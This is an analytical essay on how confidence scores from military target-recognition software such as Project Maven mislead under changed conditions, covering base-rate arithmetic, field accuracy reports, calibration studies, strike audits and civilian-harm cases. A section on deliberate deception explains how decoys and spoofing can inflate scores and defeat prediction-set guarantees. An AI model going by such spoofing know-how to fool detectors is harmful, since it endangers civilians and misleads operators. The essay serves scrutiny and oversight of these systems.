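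The images can change when snow covers the road, dust hangs over it, or a new drone films from a steeper angle, so that an army truck no longer looks as it did in the training pictures. The mix of objects can also change. A detector that engineers tested near a front line, where half the vehicles were military, may move to a town where 2 percent are, though each type of vehicle looks the same in both places. The meaning of an object can change while its appearance stays the same, as when an army requisitions civilian lorries or sells its old trucks to farmers.

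Only a changed mix has an exact correction.

### When the mix of vehicles changes

Suppose the scores are calibrated for a place where half the vehicles are military. Nine in ten vehicles that score 0.90 there are military trucks, so the odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule splits these odds into two factors:

odds that the vehicle is military = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The base-rate odds are the share of military vehicles divided by the share of all others. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a military truck gets this score than another vehicle does. Where half the vehicles are military, the base-rate odds are 1, so a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9, means the likelihood ratio is 9. This ratio depends only on how the vehicles look to the detector, so it is still 9 in the town if they look the same there. In the town, 2% of vehicles are military, so the base-rate odds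 are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184 / 1.184, or about 0.16.

Counting vehicles gives the same answer. Suppose the test included 5,000 military trucks and 5,000 other vehicles, and 900 of the trucks (18 percent) and 100 of the others (2 percent) scored 0.90. Of the 10,000 vehicles in the town, 200 are military. At the same rates, 36 military trucks and 196 other vehicles would score 0.90, so the probability that a vehicle with that score is military is 36 out of 232, or 0.155. The detector makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but the town has far more civilian vehicles for each military truck.

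| Military share of vehicles in the field | Probability when the score is 0.60 | Probability when the score is 0.90 | Probability when the score is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 50% (as in the test) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

If a commander set a minimum score of 0.95 in the town, labels that just met it would be right only 28 percent of the time. A label there would need a score of about 0.998 to be right nine times in ten.

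With more than two classes, engineers multiply each score by the class's share in the field divided by its share in the test, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For example, a system might score an object 0.90 for military truck, 0.07 for civilian lorry and 0.03 for bus after a test in which the three classes were equally common. If the field has 2 percent military trucks, 78 percent lorries and 20 percent buses, the corrected scores are 0.23, 0.69 and 0.08, and the top label changes to "civilian lorry".

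Software could present the likelihood ratio, for example "a military truck is nine times as likely as another vehicle to produce this score". That ratio doesn't depend on the mix of vehicles, so staff would have to ask how common military trucks are on this road. A score of 0.90 on its own depends on how common military trucks were in the test, and nobody can tell that from the screen.

The same arithmetic can also raise the probability that a detection is hostile. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an argument for tolerating more errors in a war at sea, which Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Project Maven, has heard from people involved in military AI. The argument is that once commercial ships have had time to leave a declared stretch of water, nearly everything left in it is hostile, so the software only has to detect that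 something is there. The calculation is correct, but if the software cannot tell a warship from a trawler, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that a detection is hostile equals the base rate, whatever score appears on the screen. The strike then depends on the assumption that the fishing boats have left. Manson adds that a force would have to be very careful about its own vessels.

### Why the field base rate is rarely known

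The correction needs the true share of military vehicles, and an armed force would normally have to use the detector to count them. It is possible to work backwards from the detections. If the software flags a share q of all vehicles, and it flags a share a of the military ones and a share f of the others, then

q = a × (base rate) + f × (1 − base rate), so base rate = (q − f) / (a − f).

With a = 0.18 and f = 0.02, as above, the software flags 2.32 percent of the vehicles in the town, and the formula correctly gives a base rate of 2 percent. If dust makes the town's lorries look slightly more like army trucks, f there might really be 0.022. The software would then flag 2.52 percent, and staff who still used f = 0.02 would get a base rate of 3.2 percent. A change of 0.2 percentage points in the false alarm rate would raise the estimate by more than half. The method is weakest where military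 vehicles are rare, because nearly all the detections are then false alarms.

It is also unclear which vehicles to count when estimating the share that are military. The share in the province differs from the share on this road after midnight, and a drone rarely films a random sample of either. If the commander sent the drone because an informant reported a convoy, the share among the filmed vehicles is higher, and analysts are right to use the higher figure. But they can't then count the report again as separate evidence for the label. The share may also change within days as convoys pass or families flee.

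If staff believe only that the share is between 2 and 20 percent, they can conclude that a label scored 0.90 has a probability between 0.16 and 0.69 of being right. A range that wide is a good reason to send a second sensor.

### Reports from the field

When the images change, the likelihood ratio changes too, and somebody has to measure it again because no formula gives the new value. Armed forces have published few such measurements, and only the best known includes both a confidence score and an accuracy.

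In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target recognition program began with slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Under these new conditions the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its own confidence was 90 percent. Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the errors, and he blamed the training data. He didn't say how many images were involved. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so the article doesn't show which change caused the errors.

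There are more figures for Project Maven, but none comes with a confidence score. In 2024 Bloomberg reported, according to the Kyiv Independent, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70 percent. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or other objects in snow. They also missed tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing the damage after a strike.

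The military then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and commercial vendors retrained the algorithms on them. Accuracy recovered, but Manson says this took time. Ukraine began receiving Maven-assisted target information regularly in May 2022, about three months after the invasion, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and a force has the fewest pictures of its enemy in the opening days of a war. The Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese ships in 2023 to prepare for this problem. It has since shown the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a detector that recognises a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still below what anyone would want. On a vessel with only one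 camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

Nearly all the Maven figures come from one reporter's sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also measure different things. The Bloomberg figures appear to give the share of tanks that the software identified, while Kraus's statement that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were incorrect concerns the share of labels that were right. The soldiers' score of 84 percent is also hard to reconcile with Manson's later remark that the project struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. Low accuracy need not make confidence scores misleading. A detector that was right 30 percent of the time in snow and reported 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer could safely use it as a hint about where to look. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding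 in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

### Measuring scores under worse images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether confidence scores fall along with accuracy. They took 16 networks that convert an image into a list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on each network's output. Eight of the networks had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The classifiers labelled aerial and satellite scenes from four datasets, first in clear images and then in images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 16 networks and the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy.

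| Images | Accuracy | ECE, networks trained on satellite and aerial images | ECE, networks trained on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, level 3 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, level 3 of 5 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Confidence scores stayed high under heavy cloud even though accuracy was low. Low accuracy is expected in those conditions, since a person couldn't identify much either, but the scores should have fallen too. Almost every network became overconfident, and more so as the images got worse. At the middle level of cloud, about one label in three was right, but the average score was still around 0.7. The general's anecdote therefore fits a pattern seen under controlled conditions.

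Choosing the network that was best calibrated on clear images would not have protected a buyer from poor calibration under cloud. Of the 16 networks, Swin-Tiny had the highest calibration error on clear images, 0.064, and the lowest under medium cloud, 0.09. Clay's error rose from 0.025 to 0.50. Lehmann and colleagues compared the networks' calibration rankings in clear weather and under cloud using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, and found a value of 0.07. Swin-Tiny was only average under motion blur, so a force would have to test networks under each condition it expects.

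Networks trained on satellite and aerial images had a larger average calibration error than the other group at every severity of all three kinds of image damage. One possible reason is that their internal representation of an image barely changes when cloud covers the scene, so the classifier's confidence score doesn't drop. The evidence for this is a correlation across networks, and one of them, Panopticon, had a representation that also changed little but was the least overconfident by one measure. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't prove that training on satellite and aerial images caused the larger error.

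Discarding the tenth of labels with the lowest scores should remove mostly errors and raise the accuracy of the rest. As the images got worse, this gain shrank to nothing, and for a few networks discarding those labels slightly lowered accuracy. In bad weather, raising the threshold that hides weak detections from the reviewer would leave fewer nominations, and those would be hardly more likely to be right.

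The cloud and noise in this experiment were artificial, and the networks classified whole scenes, not single vehicles. The size of the errors may not carry over to a truck detector used over a snowy road, though their direction probably will.

A calibration figure can also improve when a model labels less of the scene. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision models for search-and-rescue (SAR) robots on computer-generated images of a disaster arena and on photographs of the physical arena. One was a YOLO model, a widely used type of detector that marks out and labels regions of an image. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.448 on the simulated images to 0.035 on the photographs, where 98.5 percent of its labels were correct. But it labelled only 1 percent of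 the pixels in the photographs, down from 6 percent in the simulation, and ECE covers only what a model labels. A truck detector that finds only the few vehicles on cleared asphalt and misses everything parked in snow could pass a calibration test in the same way. A calibration figure from the field is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the scene, or of the known objects, the model labelled.

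### Attempts to repair the scores

Engineers usually correct confidence scores with temperature scaling, which they fit on labelled images. In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, those images were all clear, as a force's own would probably be before deployment. For the networks trained on satellite and aerial images, scaling changed the expected calibration error (ECE) under medium cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. The scores for clear images were already nearly right, so there was little to correct, and those images contained no information about cloud.

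Corrections fitted in simulation made confidence scores on photographs more accurate for one rescue-robot model and less accurate for another. The terrain classifier was badly overconfident in both settings, with an expected calibration error of 0.385 in simulation and 0.403 on photographs. Isotonic regression, fitted in simulation, cut the error on photographs to 0.071. For the YOLO model, temperature scaling raised the error on photographs from 0.035 to 0.642. Its scores in simulation had been much too high, so the fitted correction lowered them sharply. On the photographs its few labels were nearly always right, and the correction pushed their average score down to about 0.34. The corrections worked only where the model was wrong in the same way in both settings, and a force can't check that without labelled images from the new place.

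Roschewitz and colleagues ran the widest test of repairs to confidence scores under natural shifts. Their eight tasks included new hospital scanners, new geographical locations and, in four tasks, changed class proportions.

- Adding a few irrelevant pictures to the calibration images made the corrected scores more reliable under shift on all eight tasks. The pictures showed textures, had nothing to do with any of the tasks, and numbered about a tenth of the calibration images. Temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shift. A likely reason is that the model has no right answer for a texture, so the fit settles on lower scores overall.
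- Two changes to training helped when engineers made no correction afterwards. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 for the correct label with a slightly lower number, and entropy regularisation penalises very concentrated scores. Together they gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and halved it on two. Neither did as well alone.
- Fine-tuning a large pretrained model gave better calibration under shift than training from scratch, whichever correction followed.

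Most of these gains had a drawback, because on several tasks the methods that did best under shift had larger errors on ordinary images. Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different kind of classifier, a Gaussian process. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The force, not the software vendor, should decide which conditions matter more.

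The two studies' findings on ensembles seem to conflict. Roschewitz and colleagues rank averaging several models among the most effective methods. Lehmann and colleagues found that it helped only partly, and that it slightly raised the calibration error for six of 15 networks under the heaviest cloud. The results probably differ because the studies averaged different things. Lehmann and colleagues trained five simple classifiers on top of the same network, so all five received the same flawed representation of a cloudy image. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three separately trained models from a pool with different architectures. If this explanation is right, five copies of one vendor's detector are less useful to a reviewer than two detectors with different origins.

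### Prediction sets after a shift

The guarantee for prediction sets usually no longer applies when conditions change, because it requires the new data to be exchangeable with the calibration data. Prediction sets look like an attractive fix because their guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores.

Argüello Ron and colleagues built prediction sets for their terrain classifier, which chose among five labels. The standard method returned all five every time, so the set always contained the true label, as promised, but did not help the operator identify the terrain. This happened because the classifier nearly always gave one label a score of almost exactly 1, whether or not it was the right one. The method adds up the scores from the highest label down to the true one, and almost every sum was 1. The cutoff was therefore also 1, and every label passed. A variant that gives more weight to calibration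 images resembling the new ones failed in the same way.

Adaptive conformal inference was the only method to give informative sets at every target rate. It adjusts its own error rate after each image:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α(target) − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step, 0.01 in this study. With a target error rate of 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.0095, which makes the following sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. On the photographs, the sets contained the true label 95.7 percent of the time against a target of 95 percent, and 80.6 percent against a target of 80. The sets held an average of 4.2 of the five labels at the 95 percent target, ruling out less than one, and 2.5 at the 80 percent target.

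The method also requires the true label after each image, which the experiment could supply immediately. A force that nominates trucks as targets in enemy territory often never learns whether an identification was correct, and when it does, it learns late.

The 95 percent rate can also fail when the mix of vehicles changes, because it is an average over the classes in the calibration data. If the sets contain the true label for 99 percent of lorries and 91 percent of military trucks, the average is 95 percent where the two are equally common, but 91.8 percent in a convoy area where nine in ten are military. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, which takes at least 19 labelled images per class for a 95 percent rate. The guarantee then holds for both classes whatever the mix, as long as the vehicles look the same as those in the calibration data.

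The reviewer still can't tell from a prediction set's error rate how often the set "military truck" is right. In the town with 9,800 civilian vehicles and 200 military ones, a 5 percent error rate allows the sets for 490 civilian vehicles to leave out the true label. If there are only two labels, all 490 sets could contain only "military truck". Even if all 200 military vehicles also received that set, 71 percent of the vehicles with it would be civilian. Prediction sets therefore need the base-rate correction as much as scores do.

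### When the meaning of an object changes

Suppose a militia takes over 300 of a town's 2,000 lorries to move fighters and shells. The detector still labels them "civilian lorry, 0.95", which is right by the standard of its training data because they are civilian models. But 15 percent of the town's lorries now have a military use that the label doesn't show. The reverse case, where military trucks pass into civilian use, is more dangerous for civilians. In the earlier example, the label had a 0.9 chance of being right and such a truck had a 0.8 chance of still being in military use, which gave a 0.72 chance that both were true. If the army withdraws and sells most of its trucks, and the 0.8 becomes 0.3, the result is 0.27. The software would still report 0.90, and checking its labels against the vehicles' make and model would find no errors.

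Individual images of the trucks look exactly as they did before this shift, so warnings about unfamiliar inputs won't detect it. Retraining would require engineers to label the same picture differently than they did last year. The information has to come from another source, such as people who know who drives the trucks, sales records, or a camera that follows a truck for an hour.

Tanks that lost their turrets in Ukraine are an intermediate case. A wreck looks different from a working tank, at least to a person, but a class called "tank" covers both. The difference doesn't matter for counting how many tanks an enemy brought to the front, but it is the main consideration in deciding whether to fire a missile at one.

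### When an opponent causes the shift

Unlike the weather, an enemy can cause software errors on purpose. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported that the Pentagon was worried that software could be deceived into finding targets that don't exist and overlooking ones that do. Defense One drew the same lesson from the missile test, where a change of sensor and angle was enough to make the software fail, even though nobody intended it as an attack.

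Deception can make a score misleading without making the detector any worse. On the front line where the scores were calibrated, 900 military trucks and 100 other vehicles scored 0.90. If the enemy sets out as many decoys as it has trucks, and the decoys score the same as real trucks, another 900 objects will score 0.90. Only 900 of the 1,900 objects with that score, or 47 percent, will then be military trucks. To correct for this, the staff would have to know how many decoys there are, which the enemy will try to hide.

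Deliberate deception undermines the guarantees for prediction sets more directly. They assume exchangeability, meaning that the next image could as well have been one of the calibration images, and that is false when someone who has studied the software's errors arranges what the camera sees. Adaptive conformal inference does better in theory, because its long-run average holds for any sequence of images, even a hostile one, as long as the true labels keep arriving. But an opponent can accept 95 correct sets out of 100 if the other five are for the vehicles it most wants to hide, or for a bus it wants its enemy to hit. A successful test also does not stay valid for long, because an opponent who sees which vehicles the other side strikes and which it ignores can change its methods within days, while retraining the detector for Ukraine seems to have taken weeks or months.

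## Checking confidence scores against what really happened

Checking whether a score of 0.90 is calibrated requires a set of past labels scored 0.90 and the truth about each object. On a test range, the engineers know the truth because they parked the trucks themselves. In war, somebody has to find out what each object was, and few people have the time or a reason to.

When a reviewer rejects a nomination, the drone usually moves on, and nobody learns whether the vehicle was a military truck. When a commander approves one, the missile burns the paint, cargo and papers that could show what the vehicle was, often in territory the attacker can't visit. Staffs assess the results of strikes, but they ask other questions. US doctrine has them look at the physical damage, then at whether the target can still function, then at the effect on the larger system it belonged to, such as a supply network.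 A strike that burnt out a delivery lorry mislabelled "military truck" would pass the first two checks.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Suppose an armed force wants to confirm that labels scored 0.90 are right 90 percent of the time, to within five percentage points. The usual formula for the number of outcomes is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share of correct labels, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side that gives 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. A margin of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

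Those 138 outcomes cover only one set of conditions. A force that uses two cameras, by day and by night, on snow and on bare ground, has eight combinations and needs about 1,100 outcomes. That is a lot to investigate, but not unreasonable. Brian Hudson's opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 US strikes in Iran, almost all supported by Maven, so 1,100 would be about 8 percent of that total.

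The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Ten trucks in one convoy share the same light, dust and paint, and a detector that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of objects in each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With convoys of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 138 outcomes then give about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 to 12 percentage points.

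A force can detect or rule out a gross failure with far fewer outcomes than it needs to certify the score. If the scores are calibrated, 20 labels scored 0.90 will include 14 or fewer correct ones only about 1 percent of the time. The missile-recognition program that was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent would have got about 5 of 20 right.

### Counting only struck targets

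Checking more outcomes doesn't help if they are unrepresentative. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 vehicles as military trucks, each with a score of 0.90, but only 700 are. Reviewers approve 665 of the real trucks and 120 of the other vehicles. After the strikes, investigators identify 60 percent of the real trucks that were struck, because they leave military parts behind, but only 25 percent of the other vehicles.

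| Group of vehicles | Military trucks | Other vehicles | Share of labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nominations | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Approved and struck | 665 | 120 | 85% |
| Struck and later identified | 399 | 30 | 93% |

Outcomes are known only for the 429 identified wrecks. Without any assumption about the other 571 vehicles, those outcomes show only that between 40 and 97 percent of the labels were right. Staff who checked only the identified wrecks would conclude that the software was slightly more accurate than its own score indicated, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. That margin accounts for chance variation but not for how the cases came to be in the sample.

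The rise from 70 to 85 percent came from the reviewers, who threw out 180 wrong nominations, but the calculation counts it as the software's performance. A commander who saw 93 percent might well decide that the reviewers were no longer needed.

The remedy is to pick cases for follow-up at random, including rejected ones. If staff kept a drone on one in five of the 215 rejected vehicles until they knew what each one was, they would expect to find about 7 military trucks and 36 other vehicles. Multiplying by five gives the 35 and 180 that the reviewers rejected. Investigators also need to follow up a random sample of the struck vehicles until they know what each one was, instead of choosing the easy cases. This probably won't happen unless somebody orders it, mainly because a force at war would rather spend the drone hours finding targets.

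Outside investigators face the opposite bias. Relatives and local reporters come forward when civilians die, so the cases they bring are mostly alleged mistakes and cannot be used to estimate how often the labels are right.

### Maven's early years in Somalia

The best outside attempt to measure results is Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026 with The Intercept and Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from military strikes. It uses Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

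| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths were due to the extra strikes and 19 to the higher average toll per strike. The change in the last row, from about 9 of 64 strikes to about 31 of 153, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a difference that large would occur by chance roughly one time in four even if nothing had changed.

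But the rules for strikes had changed as well as the software. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab before then only if they threatened the United States, and afterwards could kill anyone they judged to be a member. The Intercept adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military began using private contractors more. How far practice loosened is open to dispute. General Thomas Waldhauser, who then led US Africa Command (AFRICOM), said in April 2017 that he would still require near-certainty that no civilians would be harmed, Informed Comment (2018) reported.

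The designation came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes fifteen months under the old rules with nine under the new. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven would better separate the effect of the new rules from that of Maven, but it would leave very few strikes to count. Maven could also have added to the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

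Shabibi is right that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm. The same data give no evidence that AI caused the increase, and The Intercept doesn't claim that they do. It calls establishing AI's role in a large enough sample "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Airwars records can't be used to check calibration because they contain no labels, scores or rejected nominations.

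The article carries no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said the technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In March 2019, AFRICOM said that none of its strikes had killed or injured a civilian. *Pentagon Denies Causing Civilian Casualties in Air Strikes Over Somalia* (2019) reports that the command based this on post-strike analysis, using intelligence methods that outsiders don't have. Yet according to The Intercept, a military investigator had already found that a 2018 strike killed a woman and a child, and the command admitted it later in 2019. The investigator blamed faulty intelligence and rushed targeting but concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. Nobody has linked that strike to Maven, but it shows that an armed force can know the true outcome of a strike and leave it out of its public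 count.

### The van near Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men in a van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

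The military maintained that the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots, and US Central Command called the force "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled". NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined the confidential review behind that position. The warning shots landed about 15 metres in front of the van. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to respond. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, a sign of weapons on board, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. NPR found no indication that the reviewers had visited the site or contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record of such an annex.

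Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the review focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, and did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. Only an answer to the second question can show whether an identification was correct. In 2024 Central Command promised a "final determination" of the men's status, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi reports that the military never released the result.

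Maven's detection was probably correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. Nobody has published the label or the score, but anyone reading a log that stored only "vehicle: correct" would count that night as a success for the software. If the men were farm workers, people drew the wrong conclusion from the detection. A useful record therefore needs separate findings about the label and the target.

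### What a usable record would hold

Checking confidence scores against outcomes requires knowing which strikes used AI, and US records currently seem not to show this. In February 2024 American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that Maven helped to identify targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer meant. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

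For the truck nomination, a sufficient record could look like this:

| Entry | Invented example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Label and all scores | Military truck 0.90, civilian lorry 0.07, bus 0.03 | Comparing scores with results |
| Model version and threshold | Version 4.2, hides scores below 0.85 | Keeping one version's results apart from the next one's |
| Conditions | Drone camera, steep angle, snow, date and place | Measuring calibration for each condition |
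| Decision and reason | Rejected after 40 seconds: vehicle stopped at every shop | Measuring how well reviewers tell right from wrong |
| Finding on the label | Civilian lorry, from two hours of further video | Measuring calibration |
| Finding on the target | Delivery round, no military use | Separating wrong labels from wrong conclusions |

Software can fill in every field on the form down to the decision, but people need to record the findings. They should not see the confidence score while they work, because a 0.90 on the form would bias them towards agreeing with the machine's label. The form also needs an "unknown" option, or staff will be tempted to copy the original label when they cannot tell what was there.

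The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, uses AI so routinely that it has already created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure had been kept with each nomination through to the strike file, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

Findings about a strike can also arrive long after it. The United States accepted responsibility for more than 140 civilian deaths in two 2025 strikes in Yemen only in a report that became public in August 2026, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Engineers may replace a model several times in that period, so the record has to stay open to new findings and the old version has to remain available for testing.

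### Who could audit it

The unit that carried out the strikes and the software vendor both have an obvious interest in what the check finds. Outside groups can supply data on outcomes but can't see the classified scores. An auditor needs security clearance and independence from both the unit and the vendor. Two Pentagon offices come close to meeting these requirements, but both lost most of their staff in 2025.

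The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times (2025) reported a planned cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and, after a partial recovery, 45 in January 2026. The office's size before the cut is less clear. The posts in GAO's table for May 2025 add up to 89, but a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites GAO for a figure of 126.

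The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO found several causes for the drop. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data, which a contractor now holds. A log of confidence scores and outcomes would need that kind of repository. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to the office's public annual reports from its website. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes the official reason as strengthening "operational security posture" and has put copies of the reports online.

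The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, founded in 2023, was the Pentagon's main centre for preventing and assessing civilian harm. Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm records, the nearest thing it had to a collection of outcome data, and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents.

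A third office, which has overseen the responsible use of military AI since 2022, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to another GAO review described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). All this means that fewer people can find out whether a particular system went into use with misleading scores, though it doesn't prove that any did.

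Hudson argues for a rule that would suspend a system in similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. An enemy could fake such evidence to get a useful system suspended, so it would matter a great deal what counts as credible. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development, but Hudson notes that the bill contains no automatic pause.

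## Warnings that an input is unlike the training data

Records of past outcomes can show that software fails on a certain kind of vehicle, but often only months after the strikes. A reviewer looking at a truck on the screen needs a warning immediately, so it has to come from the image or the data recorded with it. Engineers have built many programs that compare a new image with the training data and flag it if it looks out of place, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Such a program, or novelty check, runs alongside the object detector that draws the boxes.

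### Why an unknown object still gets a label

Softmax scores add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so a tractor still gets one of the three listed labels: military truck, civilian lorry or bus. A score of 0.90 for "military truck" means that this label fits much better than the other two, but it may still fit the image badly.

Training gives the network no reason to give the tractor a low score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained only to tell trucks from cars. It could label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars. The training data included no dogs, so learning to tell dogs from vehicles would not have reduced the model's training errors.

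An unfamiliar object can score higher than real trucks. The last layer of a typical network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an object shows the same mix of features as the truck but twice as strongly, its logits are about twice as large. Logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.6 become 8.0, 3.0 and 1.2, which raises the score for "military truck" from 0.90 to 0.99.

Object detectors that score each class separately can give every label a low score when they meet an object missing from their training data, such as a tractor. The tractor may then fall below the threshold and disappear from the screen, leaving nothing to attach a warning to. Detectors also often report objects that aren't there. *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (2025) notes that many false detections in aerial images come from the background, so an "unknown" may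 be a new kind of vehicle or a patch of ground.

Engineers could add an "other" label and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An armed force could train a network to label tractors as "other", but could not do the same for vehicles that nobody thought to photograph.

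### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

A novelty check gives each image a number, and staff choose the threshold at which it raises a flag. The simplest check flags an image if its highest label score is low. That score measures how strongly the model favors one listed label over the others, so the check passes any unfamiliar object with a high score and flags familiar vehicles that are hard to make out, such as a truck half hidden by a tree.

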